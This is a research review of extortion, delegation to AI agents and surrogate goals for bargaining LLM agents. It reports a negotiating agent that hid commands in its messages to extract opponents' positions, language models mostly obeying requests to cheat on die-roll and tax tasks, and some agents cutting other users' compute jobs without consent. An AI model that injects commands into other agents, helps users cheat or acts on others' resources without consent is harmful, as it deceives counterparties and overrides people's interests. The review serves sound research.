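Suppose the owner keeps full concern and hires a delegate with *w* = 0.25. If the delegate handles only threats, the extortionist can get at most 20 and stays away. The owner still decides about the flood defences, spends 40 on them and comes out 60 ahead. If the delegate decides everything, the extortionist still stays away, but the delegate rejects the flood defences, leaving the owner 60 worse off each time.

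| | Owner decides everything | Delegate handles threats only | Delegate decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most an extortionist can take | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Is a threat worth making? | yes | no | no |
| Does anyone pay for flood defences? | yes | yes | no |
| Loss at each peaceful opportunity | none | none | 60 |

An owner who came to care less about what they protect came out ahead only if threats were very common, but a delegate who handles only the bargaining just has to save the owner more than the fee. If the fee is 4 a year, the delegate is worth hiring if the owner would otherwise lose 80 to a threat more than once every 20 years.

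But the extortionist must know about the delegate. An extortionist who expects to deal with the caring owner may take the hostage and demand 60. The delegate then refuses, and the owner faces an expected loss of 80 instead of paying 60.

Fining the delegate for losing the hostage would repair the broad mandate only if the fine applied to floods and not to threats, so the owner would again have to separate the two kinds of decision. The delegate values the hostage at 25, so it would take a fine of at least 15 to make flood defences worth 40 to it. If the fine also covered kidnappings, the delegate would have 40 at stake there too and would pay up to 32, which is enough to make extortion profitable again.

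Schelling described a similar separation in trade talks. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one may try to win concessions by threatening to raise another tariff out of spite. The threat fails if the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss anything except cheese and cars. Their narrow instructions protect them from extortion, and their government can still care about its other exports.

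Real ransom consultants want the hostage back alive, because no one would buy a policy from an insurer if the hostages it covered often died. They differ from the family mainly in caring about the next case too. This makes them safer to employ than the model's indifferent delegate, but also easier to extort.

### When both sides send someone hard

Suppose a gang would release a hostage for anything above 10 and the family would pay up to 80. If only the family sends a hard bargainer, who will pay no more than 20, the two sides can still agree on a ransom between 10 and 20. If only the gang sends one, who would kill the hostage rather than take less than 30, they can agree on anything from 30 to 80. If both do, no ransom is acceptable to both bargainers. The gang gets nothing and the family probably loses the hostage, although any ransom between 10 and 80 would have left both sides better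 off. If each side has an even chance of sending a hard bargainer, and neither can see what the other has done, talks fail a quarter of the time.

Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter who each post a final offer before receiving the other's. Both are then committed to incompatible positions. Someone who sees that the other side has already committed would do better to give way, which is another reason to make a delegate's instructions visible early.

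Fershtman and Judd's firms also suffer when both owners delegate. Each manager acts as if a unit cost 8, and each firm makes 24 units and earns 288, instead of the 400 it would have earned without delegation. However, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that owners can use contracts to reach any outcome that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other, provided everyone knows all the contracts. Competing firms might meet that condition, but a gang is unlikely to disclose its negotiator's contract.

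### Keeping the detachment out of the family

A ransom consultant has little influence over anything except the kidnapping, and the job is short. Control Risks' *Unrivalled expertise in Confidential Crisis Response* reports more than 5,200 cases and 62,000 case-days over five decades, or about 12 days a case, though this includes extortion and detention as well as kidnapping. The consultant, who does this for a living, is the one who has become "made of ice", and when the hostage comes home and the consultant leaves, the family still cares as much as it did before.

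The people who pay also still want the hostage back. A family needs no incentive, but an employer might, and the threat of lawsuits helps provide one. According to *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report on kidnapping and ransomware by the London defence think tank RUSI, insurers make sure that companies meet their legal duty of care to staff, because breaches would lead to expensive claims. Policies often also pay for counselling after a release.

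Families do not always trust the arrangement and may suspect that the consultant is trying to save the insurer money at the hostage's expense. *The Price of a Life*, a chapter on ransom bargaining, calls this a false impression, because kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have got everything they can. A bigger offer would just prolong the bargaining. That is a good reply to relatives who want to offer a fortune on the first day, but it is less convincing near the end, when a few thousand dollars more might bring the hostage home sooner. Shortland herself says that early, generous settlements mostly hurt other people, which means that the hostage's family could sometimes gain from one.

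Relatives must also tell the kidnapper themselves that there is no more money while he threatens their child, which the chapter describes as psychologically taxing. In the Darfur experiments, trying to be detached dulled some students' moods for at least a few minutes. A family on the telephone has to sound detached for days, and survival rates don't measure what that does to them. But they are trying to control what they say, which is closer to Epictetus's advice to the magistrate than to suppressing their love for the child.

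### Does insurance keep kidnappers in business?

In the 1980s, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher started an investigation into the kidnap insurance industry because she feared that it encouraged kidnapping. Briggs (2006), in *Is K&R Coverage a Risky Business?*, explains her reasoning that insured people would be more willing to pay and care less about the amount, since someone else would eventually cover the cost. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) adds that kidnappers who could work out who was insured would target those people and demand higher ransoms.

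Briggs replies that insurers reimburse a ransom only after the customer has paid it, and limit cover to what the customer could have afforded anyway. They also charge less to customers who take precautions. These rules address the worry about careless overpayment better than the worry that insured people will be targeted. Preventing targeting depends on keeping policies secret, and kidnappers in a dangerous area may assume that every foreign engineer has one. The Economist warns that they would then have little reason to compromise.

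Fink and Pingle (2014), in *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes*, modelled a kidnapper and a family who both know everything relevant, so secrecy offers no protection. They found that insurance still benefits a family that dislikes risk, provided it does not make kidnapping much more likely. Whether it does is disputed, and a model cannot settle the question.

Insurance alone does not restrain extortionists, as ransomware shows. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports Shortland's view that cyber insurers paid hackers' first, small demands without question because they wanted their customers back at work. RUSI found that cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate or on basic security standards, and that competition kept them from putting the common good first. The discipline at Lloyd's comes from its rules and shared information, and an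 insurance market without them can have the effects Thatcher feared.

Even insurers at Lloyd's aim to keep kidnapping small and predictable rather than end it. Consultants try to leave kidnappers with no economic profit, but that still allows them a normal return for their time. A ransom that attracts no new gangs may be enough to keep the existing ones going. Refusing every ransom might drive them out of kidnapping, but it would do terrible harm to their hostages and would work only if almost every family and company refused.

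Some of the safety that insurers provide also comes from paying in advance. Shortland explains that security consultants may steer customers towards guards, joint ventures or community projects that reward whoever controls the area, because a strongman with a steady income from foreign companies has a reason to stop others from kidnapping their staff. If he would otherwise kidnap them himself, these payments are also extortion, and ransom figures don't include them.

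## Experiments with AI delegates

A family stops relying on a ransom consultant once the hostage comes home, but an AI delegate may stay for years, with authority over far more than ransom demands. An assistant that answers a threatening message might also pay the bills, arrange hospital appointments and decide which repairs are worth the money. If it gives little weight to the hostage's interests, the hostage may also suffer in many decisions that involve no threat.

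The owner may also stop making the decisions through which people look after one another. A man who calls his elderly father every Sunday notices when the father sounds ill. If an assistant calls instead and sends the son a summary, the father may be just as safe, but the son gets less practice at noticing.

AI delegates are also much easier to adjust than people. Carlos Seoane became "made of ice" only after more than a hundred kidnappings. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and holding them steady over many negotiations. An owner who still wanted to reverse such a setting could do so in seconds.

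### What people ask a delegate to do

The most detailed evidence on whether people choose delegates less scrupulous than themselves concerns honesty rather than extortion. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them a cent for every point they reported. The real rolls totaled 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a liar could gain at most 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

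| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

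In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could either use it or report the rolls themselves. About half used it, and the results were almost the same.

People asked for the most cheating when they could set a dial instead of spelling it out. The dial exaggerates this somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who picked a middle setting out of habit counted as a cheat. But a large minority chose the setting that most favored profit. Similarly, few owners would tell an assistant to abandon a father held hostage if the ransom got too high, but many might tell it to protect their savings. This is an inference from experiments in which people lied for a few cents and there was no visible victim.

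When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare an average of 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. So the way people gave instructions mattered much more than whether the delegate was a machine.

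Köbis and colleagues also let people choose agents by their past reports, which is closer to choosing a delegate that cares less. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who could choose another person to divide money for them tended to choose whoever gave away the least. In both experiments the callous agent made its owner richer, but a parent choosing an agent to protect a child would also have a strong reason to avoid a callous one.

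### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Earlier research by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch suggests the opposite. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), the research involved 1,225 volunteers in computer experiments about self-driving cars, where each person's interests conflicted with the group's. People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, the researchers argue that this is because programming makes selfish short-term rewards less noticeable.

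*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found more cooperation in a game where a group risks losing its money unless members pay enough into a common fund. An earlier version, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), suggests that agents may weaken the influence of emotions such as revenge and fear of betrayal. If so, instructions written calmly before a kidnapping might protect a hostage from the owner's anger. The instructions might also commit the owner to refusing a ransom that the owner would later desperately want to pay.

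The people who wrote rules for the die-roll program decided in advance, yet they cheated more than those who reported in person, so deciding in advance cannot be enough to make people behave better. A more likely explanation is that cooperation in the driving game and the common fund could benefit everyone, including the person who cooperated, while honesty about the dice only cost people money. No experiment has varied both the type of delegate and who benefits, so this explanation is a guess.

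### Delegates that do not object

A human negotiator may refuse to carry out a cruel instruction. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them to follow their instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that these people obeyed 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax experiment, people obeyed 26% and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

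GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. General reminders about fairness had limited effect on the newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's own message, worked best, but a dishonest user has no reason to add one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

An owner who has come to care less after repeated threats may therefore meet less resistance from an AI delegate than from an employee. In Israel and the United States, people who still cared about hostages forced officials to soften their harshest hostage policies. A household or company that replaces its staff with obedient software could lose some of the people who would have objected.

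### Whether delegation changes the owner

Most of these experiments measured what people told an agent to do, not what happened to the people afterwards. In the experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This is a hint that delegating had not led most of them to prefer leaving the decision to someone else.

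An experiment on shared control provides stronger evidence of a change. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had pairs of people drive robotic vehicles towards each other by remote control, so that someone had to give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but they still had to settle who went first. Automatic steering removed that need by avoiding the collision for them. It stopped them from developing a habit of taking turns, and the effect lasted after the researchers switched the system off. An assistant that takes over all of an owner's dealings with other people is more like automatic steering. But the drivers were strangers in a short game, and people's habits towards their families may be much harder to disrupt.

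A population can also become more selfish through selection, without anyone's preferences changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this with people who can choose to use an AI system that is unable to betray a partner. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a person who would cooperate with a trustworthy partner gets 3 points if both use such a system. If a selfish opponent keeps the option to betray, the opponent gets 5 and the cooperative person gets nothing. Selfish people then become more common, until nobody wants the cooperative system. Letting users refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to betray them can protect cooperative people without making them less cooperative, because there is then an outcome in which both kinds of people adopt the cooperative system and do equally well.

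### Warm and hard bargainers

If a cold agent always got better terms, owners would have a reason to choose one even without threats. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues tested this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). In their competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

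Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues. In the deals that were made, though, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 80% of the time and gains 50 from each, while a hard bargainer makes a deal 60% of the time and gains 60. The warm agent averages 40 and the hard bargainer 36. If the owner also loses a hostage worth 100 whenever a negotiation fails, the warm agent averages a gain of 20 and the hard bargainer a loss of 4, and this gap widens as the hostage's value rises.

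The competition measured an agent's tone, not how much it valued what was at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones overall. Extra kindness does not necessarily win over the other side, either. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people cooperated with fair AI agents as readily as with other people, but less readily with selfish or altruistic agents.

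The agent that captured the most value for itself, Inject+Voss, hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. This trick would not work on a human consultant. An extortionist who used it on an owner's agent would learn how much the owner would pay. The agents that faced Inject+Voss rated the experience among the worst in the competition, but bad ratings would hardly deter an extortionist.

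### Appeals and threats

Some agents give in much more easily than others. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 negotiations in which one agent held $100 and another asked for money for people in need. The holder was instructed to put keeping the money first, but could give if it judged this reasonable. Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 11% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 30%. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained only 2%. After the researchers removed the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

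Training could change this behaviour greatly. After training on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuaded others and almost never refused anything, the small model Qwen3-8B gave away 84% of its money instead of 12%. Training another small model on examples of successful refusal cut its losses from 95% to 1%.

The rules banned threats, so the experiment tested resistance to begging, not extortion. It also illustrates the danger of refusals spreading to other tasks. The well-defended model kept the full $100 in 98% of its games, although every request was on behalf of someone in need. An owner might want that model to answer a blackmailer, but not to decide whether to help a sick relative. Sadab and colleagues did not test whether its refusals spread.

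Experiments suggest that current models often resist threats, and that this sometimes prevents a deal. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate meeting times for their users. They found that coercion often won an agent its preferred slot, but as many as 44.7% of the negotiations involving coercion ended without a deal.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible, which counts against the idea that a believable refusal keeps extortionists away. However, nuclear rivals can threaten each other, while a kidnapper's victim often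 cannot threaten back.

These results are evidence against assuming that any obedient AI system will give in to threats. The agents conceded less, but the results do not show how much the agents valued what they stood to lose. Owners can also specify how an agent responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests of agents with surrogate goals in which a model was told always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones.

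### A separate agent for each person

Things people care about can also suffer without threats, when each agent is trying to help its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person a separate agent with using a single coordinator for everyone. It covered 77 scenarios and tested up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max. The table gives results for the two Claude models when agents could message one another. The budget and software results are percentages of the best achievable outcome. The clinic result is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a place got a new one.

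| Task | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Booking urgent patients whose details arrived over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

In a fourth task, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

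When sharing the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Many other failures happened because agents did nothing or messages arrived too late. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action on the shared budget, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received the message by the time it paid.

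In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. They did so by changing the agents' procedures and priorities, without making any user care more. So if families with AI delegates began to neglect their relatives, researchers would have to rule out bad coordination before blaming extortion or indifference.

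### An experiment on repeated extortion

No study has exposed owners to repeated extortion and let them choose how much their agents care about what they protect. Nor has anyone tested whether such a choice carries over to the owner's own decisions or lasts after the threats stop. Existing experiments mostly involve short games. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, calls for more research on how AI delegation evolves.

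Researchers could test these questions by putting charitable donations at risk. Each participant would choose a charity, and the researchers would find out how large a donation to it the participant valued as much as $1 of their own money. In every session, an extortionist program could threaten to cancel one donation of that size, and a computer fault would cancel another unless somebody paid 40 cents to prevent it. A threat would cost the program 25 cents, and it would carry out 80% of the threats that nobody paid to stop. Participants would set their agent's concern anywhere from 0 to 1, and the program would have access to the setting.

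These are the amounts from the opening example, divided by 100, so a setting of 0.25 would keep the program away but also stop the agent from preventing the fault. Over ten sessions, a participant could lose $8 in ransoms at full concern but would forgo $6 of benefit at the lower setting, so participants would have a reason to lower it.

Half the participants would let the agent handle only ransom demands and would decide about the faults themselves. They could lower the setting without harming the other donation, so if they spent less to protect it, that would be spillover in the participants themselves. The other half would let the agent decide everything.

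A comparison group would receive bills for accidental damage instead of ransom demands, with the same timing and amounts. Making an agent care less about what it protects deters extortionists but does not prevent accidents. If both groups lowered their agents' concern equally, the likely cause would be the expense rather than the extortion.

After ten sessions, every participant could lock the agent into refusing all ransom demands, and the program would detect the lock and stop making threats. Participants would no longer need a low setting for protection, and those whose agents made every decision would gain by raising it. If they left it low, their indifference would have continued after the reason for it was gone.

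In the last week, the researchers would remove the agents and the threats, and each participant would decide whether to pay 40 cents to save a donation. With about 390 people in each of the four groups, or 1,560 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who paid. A month later, participants could divide some money between themselves and the charity in a version of the dictator game, one of two games that *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses to study what people expect of AI systems acting for them. The charity could not retaliate, so fear of punishment would not explain a generous split.

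If extorted participants lowered their agents' concern, left it low once they could lock in a refusal, and then protected fewer donations themselves, the experiment would support the claim that repeated extortion leads people to care less. If they raised it again and kept protecting donations, the change would have applied only to threats and been easy to undo. Neither result would show what a parent would do, because people may give up a dollar's donation far more readily than a child. Researchers cannot threaten anyone's children, so they would also need to follow families and companies targeted by real extortionists, and compare those who use AI delegates with those who do not.

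## Surrogate goals: giving an AI agent something harmless to be threatened with

A surrogate goal gives the decision-maker an additional concern, whereas hardening oneself, hiring an indifferent delegate or writing off a hostage removes some concern. The owner gives an AI agent an extra goal that is worthless to the owner, and makes the agent respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against the things the owner loves. Extortionists can then threaten the surrogate goal, and the owner loses nothing if they carry out the threat.

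### Burning $100 instead of spending it on advertisements

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. His rival Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on ads attacking his business. So Bob makes the agent mind Alice burning $100 as much as he would mind her spending it on the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the threat is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

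Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and earn Alice $400, and the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in lost trade. The agent is not always sure Alice is serious, so it gives in 70% of the time. She carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

| Average result per threat | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss from giving in | $280 | $280 |
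| Bob's loss from carried-out threats | $300 | $0 |
| Bob's total loss | $580 | $280 |
| Alice's gain | $250 | $250 |

Alice has no reason to object, because she gains $250 on average either way. Bob would save more if his agent refused whenever she threatened to burn money, but she would then go back to threatening him with advertisements. So the agent has to stay as easy to extort as before.

### What this does for an owner who is losing resources

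Bob still loses $280 to each threat. If his agent always gave in, he would lose $400 with or without a surrogate goal, because Alice would never have to carry out a threat. Baumann introduced the idea in print in the 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and acknowledged there that surrogate goals would not stop extortionists from taking resources or using them to become more powerful.

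Surrogate goals would therefore not stop an owner who pays ransoms from falling further behind growth maximizers. In the earlier calculation, ransoms alone were enough for growth maximizers to catch up, so surrogate goals would not delay this at all. Nor would they address Forethought's warning that people with good values could lose most of what they own without anyone carrying out a threat.

Surrogate goals would help with Forethought's other fear, that carried-out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. They also give some owners less reason to stop caring. In the opening example, an owner who cared fully about a hostage worth 100 risked losing it by refusing to pay. With a working surrogate goal, refusing no longer puts the hostage at risk, and the agent still spends 40 on flood defences because it cares about the hostage as much as ever. But an extortionist can still take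 up to 80, so an owner who mainly wants to save money still has just as much reason to care less.

Baumann suggested combining surrogate goals with other defences, such as a commitment to refuse all demands. Because that commitment costs extortionists money, they might punish an owner for making it. He therefore thought adopting the surrogate goal first might help, so that any punishment would be aimed at something harmless.

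### From a platinum sphere to a theory of bargaining

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he was then working. Baumann named them the following year. In his example, a woman who might receive death threats makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres do not occur naturally, so the new goal would not distract her when nobody was threatening her. Baumann doubted that people could change their values this way and thought the idea better suited to AI systems, though he wondered whether anger at flag burning might work as a surrogate goal for the success of a country.

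*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea into a more general theory. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps somebody and harms nobody. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change in how people bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. They do not need to predict the result or agree on what would be fair.

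The main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. The commissions would normally send armies, because a country without one would be open to invasion. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a terrible war. The two parliaments could instead agree to send only their leaders, and tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war.

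| What the commissions decide | Results with armies | Results with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it and the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each |

Because the commissions still act as if a clash would give them −3, they should make the same demands as before. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The agreement then raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. But the countries benefit whatever the commissions would have done.

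The proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they make the same choices in any two games with the same strategic structure. Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, since otherwise one country could send an army against a country that had none. A surrogate goal is similar to this agreement but one-sided, because only the potential victim changes its agent's instructions.

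Aliceland and Bobbesia have a harmless substitute for war, but many rivals don't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that payments between the players can help in such cases. They use a version of the game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

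The players write down their choices, and their agreement determines what they actually do. If only one writes "dare", the other makes a bigger concession than swerving. This concession is worth 8 to the daring player, who pays 3 of it back, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", the agreement picks at random between a crash and a double swerve, which reduces the average loss from 9 to 2. In randomly generated games, such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

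### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its business directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn some of its own money instead. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should respond to the threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat, and ignore the pointless one.

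The models needed some preparation. In early trials some never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore gave them detailed instructions about which threats deserved a concession, so the results are a poor guide to how the models would respond without such instructions. They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

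1. **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning** gave the model further training on examples, so that it would respond to threats to burn money as it did to ordinary threats.
3. **Three steps** used separate conversations. The model first checked whether a text contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the text with an ordinary threat, and then it answered the new version.
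4. **Three steps with trained rewriting** used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model answers without any information that the original threat was harmless. If it had that information, it might refuse more often, and extortionists would then have a reason to threaten something else.

Fine-tuning made responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, with the three-step method a close second and the simple prompt much worse. This ranking was the same for all the models. GPT-3.5, however, refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

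The researchers also tested whether the methods affected decisions that involved no extortion. For example, an agent that dislikes seeing money burned might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed its chance of doing so.

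| Method | Typical change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning, used together with the simple prompt | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | over 10 points |

These are rough conversions from squared differences. The researchers thought a change of over 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The three-step method did best because a model that finds no threat to burn money answers the original text as usual. Its remaining errors are also less worrying than those of an agent that has come to care less, because an agent that gives too much weight to banknotes wastes some of its owner's money but does not neglect the hostage.

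Tests of general ability showed a similar pattern. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on any model's scores.

All these models were old by 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt well enough to make the other methods unnecessary. But they may also be better at noticing that burnt money doesn't harm their owner, which would make it harder to keep them following the prompt.

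The experiment tested only how the victim responds. No extortionist chose between the two threats, so the results are not evidence that Alice would switch to burning money. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones. It is hard to say what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Why an extortionist might not believe it

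A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes that his agent has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually learn what others care about by watching what they do. A father who sits up with his sick daughter plainly cares about her. But a good surrogate goal should not affect what an agent does when there are no threats, so Alice has no such behavior to watch then. The agent could spend money on protecting banknotes to prove that it cares about them, but this would be the kind of waste that the 1,216 scenarios tested for.

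AI systems may be able to prove more easily that their surrogate goals are real. Their developers could let others inspect their goals, or an extortionist might be able to run an accurate simulation of the agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. Bob's agent would be harder to check this way because it refuses 30% of ordinary threats, so one refusal when Alice threatens to burn money would not prove that the surrogate goal is fake. She would have to see how the agent responded to many threats of both kinds.

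If Alice does not believe in the surrogate goal, she will threaten advertisements. The agent still minds those as much as before, so Bob is no worse off than he would be without the surrogate goal. A failed surrogate goal is therefore safer than a failed bluff, in which an owner pretends not to care and may lose the hostage when the extortionist tests the claim.

An agent might also want to get rid of its surrogate goal. Baumann reports an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an agent which truly hates platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats to make them, so it might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann suggests making the agent also want to keep its present goals, though he was unsure how to do this without preventing useful changes later. The three-step method mostly avoids the problem because it changes how the agent responds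 to a particular kind of threat without giving it a general hatred of burning money.

### When the extortionist knows what the threats would cost

Alice may believe in the surrogate goal and still prefer to threaten advertisements. She knows better than Bob how they would affect her reputation, and they might harm her less than he thinks. Bob can allow for this by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out, for example by having his agent mind her burning $80 as much as her spending $100 on advertisements. But this also strengthens her bargaining position.

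*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. In its example, the owner does not know exactly what either threat would cost the extortionist, and the uncertainty about each cost has a standard deviation of 1. If the surrogate threat costs her *m* less on average, she chooses it with probability Φ(*m*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When she does, the ransom rises by up to half of what she saves.

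The table uses the largest rise that the model allows. Its last two columns show the owner's average benefit after subtracting the extra ransom. The second-to-last column assumes that carried-out threats would otherwise cause the owner an average loss of 10, and the last column assumes a loss of 1.

| Average saving for the extortionist (*m*) | Chance that she threatens the surrogate | Average rise in ransom | Net benefit if carried-out threats cost 10 | Net benefit if carried-out threats cost 1 |
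|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.0 | 8.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.5 | 8.3 | −0.5 |

An owner who might lose a child should therefore accept a somewhat higher ransom to make extortionists very likely to threaten something harmless. The extra ransom can be more than the protection is worth to an owner who might lose only a little trade.

### Extortionists who ignore the surrogate

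Some extortionists never study their victims individually. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fight in which one man claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. His opponent will punch him in the face anyway, because that works on everyone else. The surrogate goal would help only if most people adopted it. Widespread adoption might be easier among AI agents than among people, since one developer could give the same surrogate goal to millions of agents.

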